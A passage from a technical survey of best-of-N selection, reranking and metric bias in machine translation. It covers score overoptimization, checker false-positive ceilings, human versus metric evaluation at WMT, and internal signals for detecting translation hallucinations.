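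*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−*x<sup>θ</sup>*) for some positive *θ*. The expected score of the best of *n* candidates then grows no faster than about (log *n*)<sup>1/*θ*</sup>, which rules out the most severe failures. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because lognormal and Student's *t* distributions have heavier tails. The bound applies only to the score and doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

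In practice, nobody knows the shape of the tail in advance. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that when a system returns the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy converges, as the list grows, to the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. A score that is informative on average can therefore still select badly if wrong answers often get the highest scores.

In the paper's example, which uses answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a score that combines many weaker checkers picked right answers to 86–93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for language model judges. On GPQA, the same score reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

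### How good can best-of-N be?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with an imperfect score. They measure the score's error, *ε*, as the root mean square difference between the score and the true quality over the generator's own candidates. (This *ε* is unrelated to the failure rate above.) They also measure how hard it is to reach good answers by sampling from the generator. This measure, *C*, compares the generator with a hypothetical better source of answers. It is the average, over the better source's answers, of how many times more likely that source is to give an answer than the generator is. If 5% of the generator's answers are right, and the better source gives only those answers in the same relative proportions, then *C* is 20.

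With quality measured on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-N falls short of the better source by at most about

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

up to constant factors. The first term falls as the list grows, because a good answer is more likely to be on it. The second rises, because selection can make any given answer up to *N* times as probable as it was under the generator. If those answers happen to be the ones that the score misjudges, the mean squared error can grow by a factor of *N*, and the typical error by √*N*.

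The best *N* balances the two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *ε* = 0.01 and *C* = 20 give a best list size of about 160 and a shortfall of about 0.13. The smallest shortfall theoretically possible for any method is about 0.045. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-N does this badly, and that it gets worse as *N* grows beyond the best value. A particular score may behave much better than the worst case.

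With a well-chosen *N*, best-of-N comes close to the theoretical minimum under the stricter condition that the better source never makes any answer vastly more probable than the generator does. Questions with right and wrong answers can meet this condition, since restricting the generator to its right answers makes each of them more probable by the same factor. Choosing *N* well is difficult because the best value depends on the score's error and can differ between questions.

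Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, instead of always returning the top one. Each of these candidates is chosen with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A parameter *β* controls the caution, and the method sets the threshold so that the average excess over the whole list equals *β*.

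Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and *β* is 0.2. The threshold is about 0.37. The method returns the top candidate 67% of the time, the second 29% and the third 4%. With *β* = 0.05, only the top candidate passes the threshold, so the method returns the same candidate as best-of-N.

The difference matters most in long lists. If one outlier among 1,000 candidates exceeds the threshold by 0.6, its probability of selection is 0.6/(1,000 × 0.2), or 0.3%, whereas best-of-N would always return it. With *β* fixed, drawing more candidates therefore does not push the selection towards ever more extreme scores. The drawback is that the method is as unlikely to select a rare brilliant answer as a rare error.

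For the experiments, the researchers took a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and selected among up to 8,192 answers to each GSM8K question. The changes in accuracy, relative to a single answer, were:

| Scoring model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

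The cautious rule helped with the weakest scorer, for which best-of-N was worse than no selection. It made little difference with the two strongest scorers. Across all tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious rule, because the researchers reported its best *β* but did not tune *N* for best-of-N. Switching from the weakest scorer to the strongest improved best-of-N far more than switching to the cautious rule did.

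### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Some systems use a checker, such as a test suite, that accepts or rejects each candidate instead of ranking them. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, *t* the share of right ones that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The checker accepts a share *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) overall. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives its accuracy as

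$$\frac{tp}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as the list grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted candidates that are right, and it doesn't depend on the length of the list.

A checker might accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, a list of ten candidates contains a right answer 89% of the time, but the chosen answer is right only 66% of the time, and a longer list can't raise that above 69%. On a harder question that the generator gets right 2% of the time, the limit falls to 16%, because most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

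In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs. They checked programs with the short test suites that come with two sets of programming problems, and used much longer suites to decide which programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the short tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. As a result, several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

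*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the short tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model writes 90 right programs and ten wrong ones, and three of the wrong ones pass. About 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model writes 20 right programs and 80 wrong ones, and four of the wrong ones pass, about 17% of its accepted programs are wrong, even though each wrong program was much less likely to pass.

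In practice a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a negative value. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Easy problems usually get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. How quickly this happened varied, and for some model families the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low.

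Strict checking can reduce the number of problems solved when there are few candidates to choose from. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined an AI agent's attempts to fix 492 software issues. With one attempt per issue, 32.5% of the fixes worked. Submitting a fix only if a language model gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct lowered the share of issues fixed to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead. Strict filtering became worthwhile from about four attempts per issue.

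Adding more judges can also fail to help. On MATH-500, at least six of eight language model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one made almost no difference there, but it raised accuracy on GPQA by up to 4.8 percentage points.

### Choosing N and stopping early in translation

Translation researchers have recently studied increasing *N* as a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each output instead of on a larger model. Tan and colleagues found that larger models were usually the better use of computation. One exception was a 14-billion-parameter model that, with about eight candidates, matched the first attempt of a 72-billion-parameter model on several learned metrics and needed about a quarter of the memory.

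Their results also allow a rough check of the noisy-score calculation. If quality and error are normally distributed, the first eight candidates should bring 44% of the gain from using 1,024, however noisy the score is. For the largest model translating English into Chinese, they brought 60% to 89%, depending on the learned metric. Gains levelled off sooner than predicted, perhaps because later samples often resemble earlier ones.

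In *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, Tan and Monz (2025) used 512 candidates per paragraph for their Japanese–Chinese entry in that year's WMT shared task. They judged that 1,024 would take twice the computation for almost the same quality. To depend less on any one scorer's errors, they ranked the candidates with three quality estimation models and chose the candidate with the best average rank. The entry came fourth out of 41 on automatic metrics but only between eighth and 13th in the human evaluation.

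Using a fixed *N* wastes computation on sentences for which a good candidate appears early. Chen and colleagues' stopping rule, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and records the best reranking score so far. It stops once that score has varied by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches, called a window. With windows of eight batches, the whole process ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for minimum Bayes risk decoding and 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast for quality estimation reranking, compared with always generating 512 candidates. Most metric scores stayed about the same.

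Nearly all the savings came from generating less. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, generating 512 candidates took 53.5 seconds per text segment on average, and reranking them took 1.4 seconds. Earlier methods that only reduced the number of comparisons made the whole process at most 5% faster.

With quality estimation reranking, stopping early sometimes improved the translations. For the strongest of the three translation models, on the 2024 WMT test set, the results were:

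| Stopping rule | Speed | Score used for selection | ChrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 candidates | 1.0× | 0.837 | 47.67 | −2.37 |
| Window of 16 batches | 1.9× | 0.834 | 48.19 | −2.16 |
| Window of 8 batches | 4.1× | 0.832 | 48.54 | −2.06 |
| Window of 4 batches | 9.2× | 0.829 | 48.77 | −2.03 |

ChrF++ counts character and word sequences shared with a human translation, and GEMBA has a language model mark errors. Higher scores are better on both. As the list grew, the selection score rose while ChrF++ and GEMBA scores fell, as one would expect if the reranker was increasingly choosing translations it had overrated. The pattern was less consistent for the other models and on the 2025 test set, and the study had no human evaluation.

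Another way to save effort is to score only some of the candidates. Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, score a few random candidates and use the results to predict the other scores, assuming that similar translations have similar scores. They then repeatedly score the candidate that seems most likely to improve on the best so far. After scoring about 70 of 200 candidates, the translations they selected averaged 0.8210 on CometKiwi, a quality estimation model. Scoring the whole list gave 0.8216, and scoring 70 at random gave 0.8149. This saves time when the scorer is large, but the system still has to generate every candidate.

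Checkers allow a simpler stopping rule. If the system would return a random accepted candidate, it can stop at the first one, because more samples cannot make an accepted answer more likely to be right. In simulations on programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping this way used 5–25% less computation for about the same accuracy. Using the saved computation on problems that still had no accepted program raised accuracy by about half a percentage point.

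A ranking score gives no such clear signal. Chen and colleagues tested how well the stability of the best score identified when stopping would barely change translation quality. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it achieved about 0.36 for minimum Bayes risk decoding and 0.16 for quality estimation reranking. Their rule also relies entirely on the reranker's own score, which kept rising for the Icelandic sentence while the translation turned into Chinese. Only a check outside the reranker could have shown that the longer list was doing harm.

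## Is the chosen output better, or only better scored?

A reranker that selects translations by a metric will raise that metric, whether or not the translations improve. For quality estimation this is true by definition, because the system returns whichever candidate scores highest. Researchers call this inflation "metric bias". A rise in the selection score is not evidence that the translations improved. A rise in a different metric may be better evidence, depending on how closely that metric is related to the one used for selection.

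### Higher scores, lower ratings

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared metric gains with human judgement in four tests, two on news and two on talks. Annotators rated each translation from 1 (no shared meaning) to 5 (perfect). The first method reranked translations with a single quality estimation model, COMET-QE. The second, a tuned reranker, combined four such models with the generator's probability, using weights that maximised COMET on separate sentences. The third was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET, and the fourth used the tuned reranker to shortlist candidates for MBR.

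| Method | English–German news | English–Russian news | English–German talks | English–French talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Tuned reranker, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score in all four tests but did not raise the human rating in any of them. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. When annotators marked individual errors in the two news tests, they found 80 critical errors in the English–Russian translations selected with COMET-QE, compared with 49 for beam search and 45 for the tuned reranker.

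The other three methods were also optimized for COMET, yet they clearly improved translations of the talks, where the generator was a small model. With the large news models, only one of their six differences from beam search was statistically significant. On English–German news, BLEU fell from 36.0 to 29.8 with COMET-QE alone, a warning sign that was absent from the COMET scores. But BLEU also fell with the tuned reranker, to 34.3, even though people rated its translations slightly higher than beam search's. A disagreement between metrics does not show which one is right, but it is a reason to ask human judges.

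### Can a different metric judge the result?

Many researchers dealt with metric bias by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether that is enough. They had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text segment in 14 language pairs. They then selected among these with 17 metrics, some of them specific to African or Indian languages, and scored each set of selected translations with the other metrics as well. Part of the result was as follows:

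| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |
| Broad ensemble | 1.09 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 57.4 |

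Among translations selected with a single metric, each metric scored its own selections best. Scores on related metrics improved too. For example, selecting with MetricX-QE, the quality estimation version of MetricX, cut the MetricX error score by 43%. Translations selected with one learned metric mostly scored better on other learned metrics as well, but worse on chrF and other word-matching metrics.

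For six of the language pairs, professional-style error marking provided the check. Raters annotated 400 segments per pair, and the same rater handled every version of a segment, so a harsh rater could not disadvantage one method. The average error scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Style, terminology and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
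| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE shortlist, then MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Broad ensemble | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Human translation | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

According to MetricX's own scores, choosing translations with MetricX removed more than half of the errors, but the raters found no improvement. They judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, even though MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both scored them as better. Evaluating with a different learned metric would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

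The broad ensemble did lower the human error score, by 16% compared with greedy decoding. It ranked the 128 candidates under each of its metrics and returned the one with the best average rank. A version that dropped the word-matching metrics and kept the learned ones did about as well, with an error score of 1.28. Combining MetricX only with its close relative MetricX-QE brought no gain over greedy decoding. As with Setiawan's 72 scoring models, adding a metric helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the others.

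MetricX, on which lower scores are better, gave the ensemble's choices 1.09 and its own choices 0.66. A researcher who used MetricX to compare the two methods would have rejected the ensemble, even though people preferred it.

Freitag and colleagues earlier found that MBR with a single learned metric, BLEURT, reduced the errors that translators marked. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such gains came mostly from better fluency and style, which large language models already have. In their experiment, even greedy decoding had fewer marked errors than the human translations, so selection had fewer errors to fix and the metric's mistakes mattered more. However, they tested only one generator, and only one rater judged each translation.

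### Fluent translations with wrong facts

Accuracy errors account for all the harm MetricX did. Selecting with it reduced style and terminology problems from 0.43 to 0.30 but increased accuracy errors from 0.80 to 0.98. For Chinese–English, accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57, while fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

In one Chinese text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." Reranking with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother sentence in which the seller does not "have it in stock yet". The rater counted this change as ten points of accuracy error, although MetricX scored the sentence as much better than the greedy version. Two other metrics, CometKiwi and COMET-22, scored it lower, and reranking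 with the broad ensemble did not choose it.

Kovacs and colleagues also expect MBR to favour an invented detail that many candidates share, because a utility metric such as MetricX does not use the source.

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR selection to find such blind spots in COMET, in a case study of translation between English and German. MBR searches many candidates for one that the metric scores highly. If the metric barely penalizes a certain kind of mistake, that mistake should appear more often in the selected translations than in translations chosen another way. Using this comparison, they found that COMET was weak on numbers and names. Further training on artificial examples of such errors did not fully remove the weakness.

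Much of a text's factual content is in its numbers and names, and a selector for truthful answers has to tell apart sentences that differ only in a number or name. Amrhein and Sennrich's method could be used to test such a selector. The selector would choose from long lists of candidates, and researchers would then read its choices and count which kinds of false statement had become more common.

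### Overfitting under every metric

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how far the problem depends on the choice of metric. A small translation model wrote 256 English–German candidates per sentence, and each of five metrics in turn served as the MBR utility. The changes from a baseline without MBR were:

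| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

BERTScore compares the words of two sentences using a language model's representations of them. COMETKiwi is used only for evaluation. Each of the other metrics rose most when it served as the utility. Probabilistic MBR, a variant that estimates the table of pairwise scores from a sample of its entries, showed the same pattern. With BLEURT as the utility, it gained 6.9 points on BLEURT and lost 1.4 on BLEU.

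These figures do not prove that the BLEURT-selected translations were worse. The metrics use different scales, so a gain of 7 on one cannot be compared directly with a loss of 1.4 on another, and COMET and COMETKiwi scores also rose. Given Kovacs and colleagues' results, though, agreement among learned metrics is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

Even the oracle score depends on the metric. The researchers calculated a separate oracle for each metric by picking the candidate that the metric rated highest against the human translation. Against these oracles, MBR with COMET achieved 75% of the possible COMET gain, and MBR with BLEU achieved 5% of the possible BLEU gain. The same candidate lists can therefore seem to leave little room for improvement or a lot, depending on the metric.

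Soetedjo and colleagues' remedy, SVD-MBR, works on the table of pairwise scores. Let *M* be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score of candidate *i* against pseudo-reference *j*. SVD-MBR first standardises the scores, then factorises the matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The method writes *M* as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. It keeps the *k* strongest, rebuilds the matrix from those alone and averages each row, as ordinary MBR does. The reasoning is that real consensus produces a pattern across many pseudo-references, while a metric's erratic scores affect scattered entries. When the utility is a learned metric, the paper reports substantial gains on other metrics. It reports less success when the utility is a word-matching metric.

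The method should help more with erratic scores than with a consistent bias. If a metric always overrates smooth sentences, it does so against every pseudo-reference, so the bias is itself a strong pattern that the method would keep. An ensemble can offset this bias if the other metrics do not have it.

### What happened in the WMT rankings

The organisers of the WMT shared tasks have to judge systems that may have been optimised for the metrics used to judge them. In 2025, 11 teams reported using MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three learned metrics with scores from two language models. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank, and said that human evaluation would replace it. The language model judges, which used GEMBA-ESA, were supposed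 to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used GEMBA-ESA as a training signal.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT often fell well behind. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 70.3 to Gemini's 78.8 for English–Estonian, and 63.2 to Gemini's 77.6 for English–Icelandic.

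The most extreme case was Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The organisers note that quality estimation models would probably miss this, because their input usually doesn't specify the target language.

Shy-hunyuan-MT is an example of training on metrics, not of reranking. Its developers used XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge as rewards, which the organisers suggest may explain the gap. The organisers saw similar drops in other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. Results varied between two systems that reranked with both MBR and quality estimation. Laniqo had a slightly better automatic score than Claude 4 for English–Italian, but human judges gave it 53.4 and Claude 72.1. Human judges ranked Algharb first for English–Chinese, ahead of several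 systems that had placed above it in the automatic ranking. Both systems also had extra training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reranking.

Combining metrics did not prevent the inflated first places, although the metrics often ranked translations of the same paragraph differently. The organisers divided each paragraph's competing translations into ten equal groups by each metric's score, and in 24% of cases two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. An average of metrics can still favour a system trained on some of them or on similar metrics.

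Human judgement also had faults. The correlation between annotators who scored the same texts ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Some English–Serbian annotators marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. But no team had optimised its system against those annotators.

WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for the general task. The 2026 findings are also out, and Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the Budapest conference, lists them under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". A companion paper on automatic evaluation concludes that compact open models are competitive judges of quality.

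Developers are moving from learned metrics to language model judges. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere evaluates its translation model with GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. *Hy-MT3* (2026) introduces a judge called TransRubric, which ranked fourth in a comparison with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The history of GEMBA suggests that once a judge is good and widely available, teams start to optimise for it, and it is no longer an independent measure of quality.

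### A fair test for truthful selection

The same inflation can affect a selector of truthful answers. In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers are true, 10% are false but convincing enough to pass an automatic grader, and 30% are false and fail. The grader therefore passes 70% of single answers. A developer trains a selector on the grader's verdicts and uses it to choose from ten independent answers per question. If the selector picks at random among the answers that would pass, about 86% of its choices are true. If it picks a convincing falsehood whenever one is available, only about 35% are true, compared with 60% without selection. The grader passes nearly 100% of the choices in both cases.

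The final grade must therefore come from a judge unrelated to the selector. For short factual questions, the judge can be an answer key, with people checking the answers that do not match it word for word. For longer answers, the judges can be people who have access to reliable sources and do not know which method chose each answer. A language model is a weaker substitute because it may share the selector's errors and approve the same wrong answers. This risk is greater if the model supplied the selector's training labels, belongs to the same model family or grades without consulting sources.

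The choice of comparisons matters as much as the grade. Each simple alternative should receive the same questions and, where it uses a list, the same candidates:

| Alternative | What it means if the selector does no better |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Sampling and selection are not worth their cost |
| A random candidate | The score does not pick out true answers within a list |
| Majority vote | Counting the answers is enough |
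| The candidate with the highest likelihood | The generator's ordinary output probabilities are enough |
| A selector using only length and format | The score may contain nothing beyond surface features |

Greedy decoding is easy to leave out as a baseline, but a selector can beat a random sample and still do worse than greedy decoding. The likelihood baseline should include a version that divides the total log probability by the number of tokens, because the total favours short answers. The length baseline also matters, because surface features did slightly better than the probe in one of the trials described at the start.

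Researchers should also report the oracle score, which for questions with right and wrong answers is the coverage. If accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the selector has achieved half of the possible gain when coverage is 60%, but only an eighth when coverage is 90%. The oracle has to use the same judge as the final grade, one unrelated to the selector, because the selector's own grader would count convincing falsehoods toward coverage.

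Tuning and test data need to contain different questions, not just different answers. Otherwise a probe could learn which answer is right for a particular question and then recognise that answer in the test. Researchers must also use the tuning questions to settle every choice that affects the result, such as which layer to read, how many candidates to draw and what threshold to set. Most of the gain that Hasan and colleagues saw on their tuning sentences disappeared on new ones. Kovacs and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their ensembles on one set of texts and reporting results on another.

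A single overall quality score can hide a loss of accuracy. Choosing translations with MetricX left the total number of errors almost unchanged but made the translations less accurate and more polished. A test of truthful selection should count false statements separately from poor style, missing detail and refusals, with separate counts for wrong numbers, dates and names.

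## Which signals inside a model can score its outputs?

A selector of truthful answers needs a score for each candidate, and the easiest place to get one is the generator itself. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) predicted the quality of a translation from what the translation model computes while producing it, without training on human ratings. To test the predictions, they had professional translators rate translations of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs on a scale from 0 to 100.

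### Log-probability

The simplest internal signal is sequence log-probability, the average log probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written. The score costs almost nothing, because the generator computes these probabilities anyway.

A translation's average token log-probability can hide low probabilities on the words that matter. Two Estonian–English translations averaged −0.50 and −0.48, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 61% and 62%, but translators rated the first 62 out of 100 and the second 1. In the second, the model gave very high probabilities to common function words, such as "the", and low probabilities to the content words. Log-probability also barely changed on unfamiliar text, averaging −0.440 on text like the training data and −0.445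 on the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like it.

### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network at each step. Developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different version of the model, and large differences between the outputs suggest high uncertainty.

Fomicheva and colleagues ran each sentence 30 times and used the runs in two ways. One was to rescore the same translation in every run and average the log-probabilities. This score did react to unfamiliar text, falling from −0.592 to −0.685. The other was to translate the sentence again in every run and measure how similar the *N* translations were to one another:

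$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(y_i, y_j).$$

For example, the model turned an Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika into "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, the model replaced "candle" with "penny", "carpenter" and "coffin" in different versions. The dropout versions of a good translation were mostly identical or close paraphrases.

The correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, were:

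| Signal | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Log-probability averaged under dropout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Trained quality estimation model | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

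The dropout signals rivalled a model trained on thousands of human ratings. All the methods did poorly on English–German, where most translations were good and there was little variation to predict.

These correlations compare translations of different sentences, which is easier than ranking candidates for the same sentence. The similarity score in the formula can't rank candidates at all, because it describes the sentence and gives every candidate the same value. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used a version that can. It compares one particular output *y* with each of ten dropout translations *h<sub>i</sub>*:

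$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sim}(h_i, y).$$

A score based on agreement between a model's runs has the same form as the score in minimum Bayes risk decoding. It also has the same weakness, since the runs will agree on a mistake that the model makes every time. Runs can also disagree when none of them is wrong, because some sentences have many good translations.

### How much of a translation comes from the source?

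Raw attention weights are a misleading guide to whether a model has stopped using the source sentence. Some earlier detectors flagged translations for which the model attended mostly to the marker that ends the source sentence, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the translations flagged this way were correct. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. Models attend to that marker when what they write next depends mainly on the translation so far, as the ending of a half-written word does.

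Their own method, ALTI+, estimates how much each input token contributes to each translated word. Within a layer, the output vector for a token is essentially a sum of parts, one from each input token. If *v* is the output vector and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the part from token *j*, the contribution of token *j* is

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert v\rVert - \lVert v - v_j\rVert)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert v\rVert - \lVert v - v_k\rVert)},$$

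where the double bars add up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part counts for more the closer it is to the whole. Suppose the output is (3, 1), made up of (2, 1) from the source and (1, 0) from an earlier translated word. The output has size 4, and the two parts lie at distances 1 and 3 from it. Their contributions are therefore in the ratio 3 to 1, or 75% and 25%.

ALTI+ then combines the layers by multiplying the contributions along each path through the network and adding the products. If a word's final representation draws 40% directly on the source and 60% on earlier translated words, and those words drew 50% on the source, the total source share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Averaging this share over all the words gives a score for the translation.

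When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word placeholder into the translation, the source share dropped sharply. But a high source share does not mean the model used the source correctly. The method also leaves out the final step that turns the representation into word probabilities. The source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish, so a threshold set for one language pair may not suit another.

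### Finding and replacing hallucinations

Guerreiro and colleagues compared the main detectors on naturally occurring hallucinations. They trained a German–English model on two thirds of a standard dataset and had it translate the rest, about 1.3 million sentences after filtering. Hallucinations are rare in text this similar to the training data, so a random sample would have contained very few. The researchers instead collected translations that at least one of ten detection methods had flagged, and professional translators labelled 3,415 of them. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations.

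The 118 worst cases were fully detached, meaning the translation had nothing to do with the source. A sentence about phones that can do almost everything except laundry and vacuuming was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were partly detached, and 86 repeated words or phrases.

Log-probability found the most hallucinations of the methods that don't need a human reference translation, and did about as well as COMET, which does need one. COMET-QE, the version of COMET that works without a reference, found less than half as many. A rule that counted repeated phrases raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive translations. The comparison leaves out any hallucination that none of the ten methods flagged, because it could not have entered the dataset.

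The researchers then tried to replace 200 translations they had flagged using log-probability. They generated ten alternatives for each with dropout switched on and used COMET-QE to choose among them. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. Choosing by log-probability instead gave slightly worse results. The model could usually translate these sentences, so most of the hallucinations seem to have arisen by chance during generation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix.

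Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same model and labelled translations to test ALTI+. They also tested two external models. LaBSE represents sentences in many languages as vectors, and the score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation. XNLI estimates whether each of the two sentences implies the other. The table shows what share of flagged translations were really hallucinations when each detector was set to catch 90% of them:

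| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| XNLI | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ was twice as precise as log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. It raised about one false alarm for every two real cases, while log-probability raised more than two for every real case. For all hallucinations together, both internal signals did poorly. Flagging translations at random would have given a precision of about 9%. A partly detached translation still draws on the source for many of its words, so averaging over the whole translation hides the words that don't.

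To test the signals as rerankers, Dale and colleagues took 200 source sentences, more than half of which the model had originally hallucinated on. They generated ten alternatives for each with dropout. Three members of the team labelled the results, with the translations of each sentence in random order:

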